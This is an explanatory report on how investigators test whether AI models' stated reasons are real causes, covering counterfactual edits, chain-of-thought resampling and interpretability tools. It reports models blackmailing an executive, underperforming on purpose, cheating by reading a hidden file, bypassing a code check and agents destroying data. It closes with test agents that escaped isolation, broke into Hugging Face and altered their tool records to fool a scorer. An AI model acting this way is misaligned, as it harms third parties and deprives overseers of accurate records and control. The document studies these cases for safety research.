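The results, averaged here over the five models, depended heavily on the task. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

| Task | AUC of the prediction | Accuracy without written reasoning | Accuracy with it |
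|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Social interactions | 0.996 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Sport | 0.910 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logic | 0.748 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

For anachronisms and social interactions, the researchers could predict the answer almost perfectly in advance, and the written reasoning hardly improved accuracy. For logic, they predicted answers much less accurately, and the reasoning helped. Sport fits this pattern less well, since the answers were fairly predictable but written reasoning still raised accuracy by about nine points.

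An answer can be predictable before the model has committed to it, so Cox and colleagues altered the model's activations as it wrote, pushing them towards the opposite answer. This changed the answer more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction did. In some cases, the model made up a fact to support the new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In others, it stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

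The push continued while the model was writing its final answer, so part of the effect may have come from forcing that answer directly. Another of the researchers' tests is clearer evidence that an early answer isn't always final. Replacing the chain of thought with "..." changed the answer in no more than 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when the researchers replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, all five models changed their answers on more than half of the anachronism questions. Misleading reasoning could therefore override an answer even when the models didn't need their own reasoning to reach it.

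The largest of the five models had only 9 billion parameters, and none had reasoning training. Cox and colleagues also tried one reasoning model, and had some success predicting its answers but little success changing them. Large agents may therefore commit less often to an answer early on, or commit in a way that this method can't change.

### When the written steps do the work

Some tasks are too long for a model to complete without writing anything down. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many consecutive steps it can carry out before producing the next token. Written steps remove this limit because the model can read its own intermediate results and continue from them. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes components called iteration heads that do this. In a counting task, for example, one reads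 "Step 4" and uses it to produce "Step 5". The chain of thought then works like the carried digits in a sum on paper, so changing a step would change the result.

Pan and colleagues also cite an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which writing out the reasoning produced large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic. It often made little difference on questions that depend on knowledge or common sense. Cox and colleagues found broadly similar differences between tasks. An unfaithful chain of thought on an easy question is therefore weak evidence about the reasoning a model writes out for a long calculation.

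Even for hints, the rates differ widely between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated Chen and colleagues' type of test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the share of chains of thought that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by kind of hint. Across all the models, it was 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which exploit a model's tendency to agree with its user.

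Young reports an even larger difference between the reasoning and the final answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. If a provider gives an investigator only the answer, the investigator could miss most of the evidence about what influenced the model.

Measured rates of faithfulness are also somewhat uncertain. In earlier work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three methods of classifying chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that tests with hints can exaggerate unfaithfulness. Chance may add to the problem, because a model can switch to the hinted answer between runs for reasons unrelated to the hint, so it has no influence from the hint to acknowledge. Young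 used a temperature of zero and a fixed seed, which reduces such switches, but variation in server load could still cause some.

A chain of thought can also contain part of a calculation and leave out something that mattered. Barez and colleagues set two separate requirements for faithfulness. The steps must affect the answer, and they must include all the important causes. The retailer's agent listed the tables by size, and if there were hundreds of them, it may have needed that list to find the largest and so choose customers_v2. The list still wouldn't explain why the agent looked for the largest table rather than the oldest, or why it didn't check whether any program was using the table.

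The remark about free space is therefore better evidence of the cause than the later mention of a duplicate, because it was in the model's context when the model produced the command and could have influenced the deletion. It still doesn't establish the cause, since the model could have treated customers_v2 as a duplicate without writing the word.

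## How stated reasons are tested

If a stated reason names a real cause, removing that cause should usually make the decision less likely. An investigator can check this with a counterfactual test, which involves changing one supposed cause, holding everything else fixed, and measuring whether the decision still occurs as often. The test does not require knowing how the model works inside.

### From a reason to a prediction

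The retailer's agent replied that it had taken customers_v2 for a duplicate of the older table. The engineer can't remove that belief directly, but can change the similar names and identical columns that gave rise to it. If the reply is right, the agent should then delete customers_v2 less often. The main rival explanation is that the agent chose the largest table, and reruns with that night's database can't distinguish between these explanations.

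The engineer needs four versions of the database. Editing customers_v2 might change other things about it that matter, so it is safer to edit its neighbours. Replacing the older table with one that holds invoices removes the resemblance. Adding rows to some other table means that customers_v2 is no longer the largest. If 3,000 runs with the original database produce 60 deletions, as in the earlier example, the predictions for 3,000 runs of each version are:

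| Older table | Largest table | If resemblance was the cause | If size was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| customers | customers_v2 | 60 | 60 |
| invoices | customers_v2 | far fewer | about 60 |
| customers | another table | about 60 | far fewer |
| invoices | another table | far fewer | far fewer |

The engineer should write these predictions down before starting and add a control, such as renaming a column in an unrelated table. If that harmless edit also halves the number of deletions, the agent is reacting to almost any change, so the other results mean little.

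Even a clear result in favour of resemblance would leave some doubt about the reply, because the resemblance might have led the agent to treat customers_v2 as a half-finished copy from the migration, not as a duplicate. Telling the agent that the two tables have different contents would help distinguish these explanations, because different contents rule out a duplicate but not a half-finished copy.

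A counterfactual test can show that a plausible stated reason was not the main one. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt asking the small model Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. But when the researchers moved the show from first on the list to last, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, although its popularity hadn't changed. The model had responded mostly to position, like the people who chose the right-most stockings.

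### Removing a sentence from the reasoning

An investigator can test a reason in a chain of thought by taking the sentence out. Deleting it once is unreliable, because the model may write the same idea again two lines later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this as follows:

1. Take a transcript that ends in the behaviour, and choose a sentence in its chain of thought.
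2. Keep the text before that sentence and have the model write the rest again, 100 times.
3. Set aside the versions whose new sentence means much the same as the old one.
4. If the idea comes back later in a version, resample from that point too. The number of rounds it takes to get rid of the idea is the sentence's resilience.
5. Compare the outcomes of the versions that never contain the idea with the outcomes when the original sentence is in place.

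For the comparison they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the outcomes are distributed identically and grows as they differ. If p_i is the share of outcome i without the idea, and q_i is its share with the idea, then:

effect = the sum of p_i × ln(p_i / q_i) over all outcomes

With only two outcomes, the difference between 50% and 53% gives an effect of about 0.002.

The researchers applied this method to a test scenario adapted from earlier work at Anthropic. The model plays an email assistant at an invented company. It reads that the chief technology officer is having an affair and plans to wipe it at 5pm. Some models then threaten to expose him. Their chains of thought can include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", and a reader would naturally assume the motive was self-preservation.

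Macar and colleagues collected 20 blackmail transcripts from each of four reasoning models. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest kind to remove, taking about one to four rounds, and removing the idea altogether had an effect of only about 0.001–0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail, such as a proposal to email the officer about his affair, had a larger effect. The researchers conclude that the self-preservation sentences look more like post-hoc rationalisations than causes.

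They call this a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether the models were protecting themselves, since a goal could influence a model without appearing in its text. The larger effect of the planning sentences is unsurprising, because a model that has just written a plan to send a threat is already likely to send it. The result helps to locate the decision in the text but doesn't explain why the model came up with the plan.

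A sentence can also pass this test while the original cause stays hidden. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a DeepSeek reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint and picked 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of each into a prompt that had no hint, let the model continue 100 times, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more text, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The written reasoning did affect the answer, but the hint had biased the reasoning throughout. For example, the model wrote "Wait", a common sign that it is about to reconsider, 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

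The researchers call this "nudged reasoning". They think the term fits such cases better than "post-hoc rationalisation", partly because most hints fail to change the answer at all. The finding means that, to test the phrase "tables that nobody needs", the retailer's engineer has to remove it from the prompt and rerun the agent from before its reasoning began. If the engineer keeps that night's chain of thought, the agent may well delete the table anyway, because the phrase has already shaped the text.

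### Edits that the model would not have written

Many earlier experiments inserted sentences that the researchers had written themselves. Macar and colleagues compared this method with resampling by adding expressions of doubt, ethical concern and the like to the blackmail transcripts. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other transcripts barely changed the blackmail rate. The model often ignored these inserted sentences or soon wrote something that overrode them. When the researchers resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the right meaning at that point, the rate changed much more, and some kinds of sentence eliminated the blackmail entirely in some cases.

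An investigator who relies on handwritten edits could therefore wrongly conclude that a reason had no influence. Resampling avoids this problem but takes a lot of computation. A chain of thought with 50 sentences needs 5,000 continuations at 100 per sentence, before any extra rounds to stop ideas from returning. Macar and colleagues accept that this makes their method more suitable for later analysis than for monitoring a model as it runs, but this limitation matters little in a post-hoc audit.

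### Changing the prompt and the surroundings

*Model Incrimination*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, deals with models that do something alarming for unknown reasons. Its method has two steps. The investigators read the chain of thought to come up with hypotheses, then test these by changing the prompt or the environment, with other methods where they help. They practised on six environments. Researchers now call this kind of work model forensics. Aditya and Gerson give detailed accounts of four investigations:

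| Situation | What the model did | What the researchers changed | Rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email to investors needs polishing, and a file reveals that the company's main client uses its product to track an ethnic minority | Kimi K2.5 disclosed this in the email | The product tracks vehicles instead of people | 65% to 35% |
| A note from an earlier copy of the model admits to rigging a test, to keep models out of weapons | DeepSeek R1 denied seeing anything suspicious | The note comes from a whistleblowing developer | 46.9% to 7.4% |
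| The model must find a secret number from unreliable clues, and can see which file holds it | Kimi K2 Thinking read the file | The clues become reliable | 76.8% to 8.1% |
| Documentation for a maths test threatens to remove the model's skills if it scores above 50% | DeepSeek R1 answered wrongly on purpose | Edits clarify that the user isn't asking for a low score | 60.5% to 4.2% |

In the maths test, R1's chain of thought was full of confusion about what the user wanted. When the researchers edited the test to clear this up, most of the deliberate failures disappeared, even though the threat was still in force. This suggests that most of the failures came from confusion, although they look like self-preservation. The same edits reduced the rate of deliberate failure for OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero, but Aditya and Gerson are less sure of the explanation for o3 because they couldn't read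 its full chain of thought.

In the email case, the researchers could compare stated motives with tested ones because they required Kimi K2.5 to justify each change to the email in an audit note. When it disclosed the surveillance, it cited protecting investors in 100% of runs, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. Yet removing the risk to investors lowered the disclosure rate only from 65% to 54%, and adding a legal opinion that everything was lawful lowered it to 56%. Removing the ethical problem had the largest effect, lowering the rate to 35%, although ethics was the motive cited least often of the three.

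When the researchers instead made the model rank its motives, human rights came first, which agreed with the tests. But ethics can't fully explain its behaviour either. Given the same surveillance file, the model disclosed the facts in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% of those to a reporter and 11% of those to landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that it mainly warned people who stood to lose money.

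The secret-number case gives more direct evidence of rationalisation. After Kimi K2 Thinking had cheated, the researchers asked it whether reading the file was a legitimate solution, and it answered yes about 80% of the time. When they asked about the same conduct in the third person, it never answered yes. Its answer evidently depended on whether the transcript presented the act as its own, so an auditor should be wary of a model's defence of something it has just done.

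### Predictions that fail

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a later post about the ICML paper, briefly describes another of the paper's cases. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check for coding errors to a software library and then save a file to the project. The library already contained many errors, so the check blocked the file. In 13% of runs the model bypassed the check, against its instructions, and its chain of thought often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

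If the model used workarounds to avoid effort, it should have used fewer when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it had misunderstood its instructions, it should sometimes have advised against fixing the errors when asked about the case in the third person, but it never did. The researchers then tested whether the model knew that the user would disapprove by letting it choose how widely a reviewer would look at its work. If it knew, they expected it to choose a narrow review more often after a workaround. This never happened. They conclude that the model has a real tendency to avoid effort, but that there is no substantial evidence of misalignment, which they define as knowingly acting against the user's intent.

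They treat the second conclusion as tentative because the model may have suspected a test or misunderstood the choice of review. They advise investigators to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, unless there is good reason to think the test would have worked if the hypothesis were true. That is reasonable for a badly built test, but it could also protect a favourite hypothesis from any evidence against it. A positive control reduces this risk. For example, before relying on the review test, the researchers could instruct a model to hide its workaround and check that it then chooses the narrow review.

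### Thousands of automated investigations

Each of these investigations took a lot of manual work. The system that uncovered the *Phineas and Ferb* example, CHIVE, automates most of it. Karvonen and colleagues describe four steps:

1. **Sample.** The system runs the model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it.
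3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt in 5–15 ways, collects new responses each time and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. **Verify.** A separate judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only one response in 30 was wrong, so the original names had caused most of the errors. The agent also showed Gemma the function without the surrounding program. The error rate stayed about the same, which ruled out the rest of the program as the cause.

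An investigation costs about $1–2 in fees for the investigating model, so a company could afford to run one after even a minor accident. The researchers don't treat CHIVE's written explanations as ground truth, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They rely only on the measured effect of each edit. The system also skips any behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30% of responses, because rarer ones are harder to measure, so it would skip an agent's deletion of a live table if that happened in 2% of runs.

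### Causes that work together or replace each other

Two causes are joint if the decision needs both, and redundant if either is enough. Changing one thing at a time can mislead in both cases. Here are invented results for the retailer's four databases, in deletions per 3,000 runs:

| Database | Both causes needed | Either cause enough |
|---|---|---|
| As on the night | 60 | 60 |
| Resemblance removed | 2 | 58 |
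| No longer the largest | 3 | 61 |
| Both changes | 2 | 3 |

If resemblance and size are both needed to cause a deletion, an engineer who tests only resemblance will attribute nearly all the deletions to it and overlook size. If either is enough, testing them separately will make it seem that neither matters.

The inputs "max" and "min" together caused Gemma's error. With both present, the model gave the wrong range about 87% of the time. The error rate fell to about 17% when the agent replaced only "max", and to about 7% when it replaced only "min". Blaming "max" alone would therefore be a poor explanation, even though replacing that word prevents most of the errors.

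In the case of the investors' email, the causes of disclosure were partly redundant. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden at first lowered the disclosure rate only from 65% to 59%. After Aditya and Gerson had removed most of the model's other grounds for disclosure, including the suggestion that the email misrepresented the client, the same move lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. They found this only because they tested combinations of changes. Ten suspected causes give 1,024 combinations, which is too many to test, so an investigator has to guess which ones to try.

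*If we had a misalignment warning shot* also warns that an edit may remove only part of a cause or accidentally change something else. For instance, if the engineer replaces the old customer table with invoices, customers_v2 becomes the only customer table, and the agent may leave it alone for that reason. The post recommends revising the edits repeatedly and looking for several lines of evidence that don't share the same weakness.

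### Looking inside the model instead

A provider can also read a model's activations, which might reveal the cause of a decision without thousands of reruns. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with CHIVE's results. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked for the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. Sometimes Claude could also use one of three tools: an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in words; or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them down into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts.

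None of the tools helped. Gemma-3-27B's AUC was 0.814 with the transcript alone and 0.808–0.812 with a tool. Other predictors did not improve either, and the natural-language descriptions lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUC from 0.793 to 0.654. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never linked the two. Opus received an explicit statement of cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

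The same types of tool had worked in earlier studies, where researchers trained a model to have a secret and then looked for it. A planted secret shows up in the activations but not in the prompt. In CHIVE's cases, the cause was already in the prompt, and the difficulty was telling which part of the prompt mattered.

Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, uses such tools in its own safety reports. In a post about the paper, Karvonen and colleagues partly defend this use. They point out that CHIVE's behaviours are mostly simple mistakes, and that the safety reports often deal with questions that editing the prompt can't settle, such as whether a model knew it was hiding something. But they add that claims about causes that rest on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence.

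Changing the activations is a stronger test than reading them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, have a model answer a question directly and then again after a chain of thought. They use a sparse autoencoder to find the features that are active at the moment of answering in both cases, subtract those shared features from the direct run, and measure the change in the probability of the answer:

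Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed)

Δp is the fall in probability, so a drop from 0.8 to 0.3 gives a Δp of 0.5. In five models with up to 9 billion parameters, removing the features shared by the two runs reduced the probability almost as much as removing the same number of the most active features. Removing the same number of random unshared features had almost no effect. The amount of overlap was a poor predictor of Δp. Cases with above-average overlap had a 54% chance of an above-average Δp, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the features that mattered most had no counterpart in the written reasoning.

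Wang and colleagues interpret a high Δp as evidence that the chain of thought is faithful. The test shows that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after the reasoning, but those features need not represent any reason. A feature that represents "the answer is B" would be active both times, and removing it would lower the probability of B. The retailer's engineer would still have to find out whether a feature for duplicate tables was active and whether removing it prevented the deletion, which requires access to the model's internals.

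### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results to train models to answer questions such as "If this phrase were removed, would your answer change?" Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes in a test where the user had stated an opinion. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 9% of those where it hadn't, though the training had not targeted this kind of test. On new cases from CHIVE, the trained models were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

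The improvement doesn't seem to come from self-knowledge. When the researchers trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same facts about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Li and colleagues had found that self-prediction worked better in a narrower test with the same two models, and the researchers aren't sure why the results differ. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and they made the strongest readers' predictions worse. On this evidence, the retailer has little reason to trust its agent's account of the deletion more than another capable model's reading of the log.

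### Choosing what to test

Tests can only support or eliminate causes that somebody has thought of, and some causes are hard to guess. In one of CHIVE's cases, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, although the channel's fame looks like the obvious explanation. When the agent changed that setting, Gemma stopped choosing the channel.

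Karvonen and colleagues doubt that finding hypotheses is the main difficulty. They took four odd behaviours that an interpretability tool had helped to explain, described them to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. The known cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. They expect that 10–100 guesses from a leading model will rarely miss the approximate cause of an unexpected behaviour. Four cases are weak support for this, especially as researchers had already solved all of them, so the sample could not have included a behaviour whose cause nobody had guessed. A list of 100 guesses also brings back the problem of false alarms.

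### From the usual cause to one act

Most of these tests measure what makes a behaviour more common across many runs, and the cause of a particular act may be different. In the secret-number case, the average combined two kinds of run, so an explanation based on it could be wrong for both. In some runs, the phrase "But maybe we can cheat" became a likely continuation within the first ten paragraphs of reasoning, and about 80% of those runs ended in cheating. Cheating was rare in the rest. The model tended to cheat more when it began by discussing the rules and the grading than when it went straight to the mathematics.

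*If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour in many situations. This definition suits a company that wants to know whether an agent will delete tables again. An investigator who has to explain one deletion should start from the transcript of that night, as Aditya and Gerson did with two of R1's transcripts from the rigged test. In the transcript where R1 concealed the rigging, a remark that the earlier copy had already done the tampering raised the rate of concealment by about 21 percentage points, more than any other sentence.

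The retailer's engineer could do the same with the agent's note about matching columns and its later remark about free space. Suppose the agent deletes the table in 90% of continuations when both are present, in 88% when the engineer resamples until the note no longer appears, and in 20% when the engineer resamples until the remark no longer appears. The remark would then be the likelier cause of that night's deletion, even if results from the four databases showed that resemblance causes most deletions. If the rate stayed near 90% whichever one the engineer removed, either might be enough to cause the deletion on its own, or the cause might be earlier in the transcript or in something the agent never wrote down.

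## What investigators could establish about the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The researchers who investigated had far more text than they could read, whereas the retailer has to explain one command by one agent.

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to attack a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some on its public model GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased research model, and meant to keep them apart from each other and off the internet. From 8 July, however, agents left each other messages in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and used it to reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems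 between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

### Three accounts of the break-in

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, which used records from its own systems. Such records can show what reached the company's servers, but not what the agents wrote before they acted.

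On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that covers the break-in, the months before it and the company's response. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

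Both companies had evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible, so neither had to rely on an agent's explanation to establish this. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

### How the sample grew

OpenAI planned a single visit for the outside researchers and then invited them back twice. The evidence changed each time:

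| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | Little with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | What kinds of message the agents sent, but not how well they coordinated |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Which agents wrote the messages, how their joint projects developed, and that some had altered records |

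Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of about 6,000 files. The rest included about 63,000 separate messages.

OpenAI had picked the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. That is a sensible way to find out how attackers got in, but the transcripts probably overrepresent agents that attacked relative to those that refused or spent their time on something else.

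Wijk and colleagues measured how much was missing from their transcripts by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for whoever wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could find the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

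For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. This time it selected them with a simple search for the message board's name. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers found the exact action behind 93 and a probable author for six more. They conclude that agents in the set were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. That is a fair best estimate, but with one miss in 100, the true share could be as low as about 95%, at 95% confidence.

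The larger set also let the researchers correct a mistake. They had taken the word "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, for a stage of some joint project. Once they could match messages to transcripts, they learned that it was an agent's name. That agent had issued about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. If the investigation had ended after the second visit, its report might have left out one of the main organisers.

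### Missing times and missing activity

Each transcript had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these timestamps with the time and computing power available. The researchers therefore estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions.

The estimated times seem accurate enough for the main sequence of events. Wijk and colleagues put the discovery of Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, the first theft of data from a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 the next morning, and the first command run on a Hugging Face server at about 16:00 that afternoon. OpenAI's times are 09:41, 04:38 and 16:07. The two accounts are not fully independent, since Wijk and colleagues used OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for some technical details.

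The accounts from OpenAI and from Wijk and colleagues also differ on some points. OpenAI dates the first entry on the message board to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the first message to about 23:00. They probably mean different events, because the agent that started the board made test entries for about seven hours before asking other agents for help. The credential counts are harder to reconcile. OpenAI counts 14 in the 10 July discovery, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones.

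Most of the transcripts were missing some activity. When an agent's container (the isolated environment in which it ran) reset, the latest part of its transcript was lost, along with the agent's memory of it. In its chain of thought, one agent mentioned messages that it had apparently sent but didn't remember. Other transcripts ended too early. The researchers believe they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

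At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The researchers suspect an outside process ended the runs, but they did not identify it. They also did not fully investigate which cheating methods agents used when they finally submitted their work.

### A model that nobody could run

The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents, and the investigators could not query it. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers had no access either. This was a reasonable precaution after the model had attacked another company, but it prevented reruns, and therefore any counterfactual test of the reasons in the model's transcripts. Even with access, the investigators would have needed hundreds of agents exchanging messages for a realistic rerun, because each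 agent's behavior depended on what the others had posted.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and scaffolding of a commercial product. This suggests that the test conditions mattered a great deal. But OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, and it calls the product ChatGPT in one passage and Codex, its coding tool, in another. It also changed the prompt and the scaffolding together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

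### Records altered by the agents

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents had altered tool records, so the log does not match what happened. The only alterations Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, such as a harmless command recorded with a result it could not have produced.

Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to reject flags that they had not obtained through the specified flaw. Whenever the researchers saw the agents reason about altering their transcripts, the aim was to fool this scorer rather than people. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

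The true share of altered transcripts is probably above 7%, because the automated search missed several cases that the researchers found in other ways. They also looked for subtler alterations and found none, though they accept that a perfect alteration would be undetectable. They argue that agents are unlikely to have gone from crude tests to undetectable forgery without leaving some intermediate cases. This is plausible, but those cases could also be in the missing parts of the transcripts.

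A tamper-evident log would not have exposed these alterations, since the entries were already false when the software wrote them. A separate record can expose them. The message board was one, because agents announced their tests there. But agents could also have tampered with the board, since they had gained administrator access to the system that stored it before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The researchers found attempts to delete messages, but none that succeeded.

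OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which seems to contradict the 96 altered transcripts. Both could be true if graders and monitors read a different record from the one OpenAI gave the researchers, but neither report explains whether they do. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they had no chance to resolve the conflict.

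### Reading the evidence with GPT-5.6 Sol

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search, classify and summarise them, with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers could check only part of it.

Some of the errors took time to find. One agent left out a large amount of data when it drew an early chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents' summaries were also sometimes too charitable. In one case, an agent under investigation had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers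 asked a second GPT-5.6 Sol agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they write that they could not rule out deliberate deception and might not have detected it. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. However, three people could not have read the material unaided in six days. A second reading by another developer's model would have helped to check for bias towards agents powered by the same model.

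Some findings depend on GPT-5.6 Sol more than others. The count of roughly 1,200 agents on the message board comes largely from a text search that anyone with the data could repeat. The count of roughly 700 attackers comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's classification, which included agents that only looked for exposed Hugging Face credentials. Classifications of attitudes are less certain still. The researchers report that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, but earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%.

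### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The Decoder's article, written before the August reports, gives the same motive. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

To compare motives, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. It labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely.

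The agents could generate flags and so no longer needed to steal them, which supports the researchers' view. But a stolen solution would still have helped an agent that expected the scorer to check its method, unless its task was impossible. The overlap in the labels suggests that the two motives could easily have coexisted.

One agent's actions offer some evidence of why it acted, beyond the reasons it gave. PHASEONE, which organised much of the work on fooling the scorer, sent other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face and the programs they had to attack. It seemed to lose interest when they found none, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have just reached the end of its run.

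A counterfactual test might show whether agents attack Hugging Face to learn about the scorer or to get solutions. Researchers could give some agents a full description of a scorer that checks how they got the flag. Those agents should attack less often than the others if the aim is to learn about the scorer, but they would have just as much reason to attack if the aim is to get solutions.

The transcripts are better evidence that agents recognised the attack as outside their task, because some wrote this down and continued. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But the researchers checked only 10–30 transcripts for this recognition, so they can't say how common it was. A search of the full set found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to do so.

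Some likely causes would not appear in an agent's reasoning. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that it had sometimes rewarded the model for exploiting its environment in unintended ways. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one training run. This could help explain why agents were so quick to use a message board, but the evidence comes only from OpenAI.

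OpenAI also points to impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Part of the reason may be that agents stop once they solve their task, so those with impossible tasks had longer to find the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning allowances were also more likely to join it.

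### OpenAI's control over the investigation

OpenAI limited the outside researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the use of improvised message boards during training in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models, the prompts, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, the influence of the benchmark. The researchers did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.

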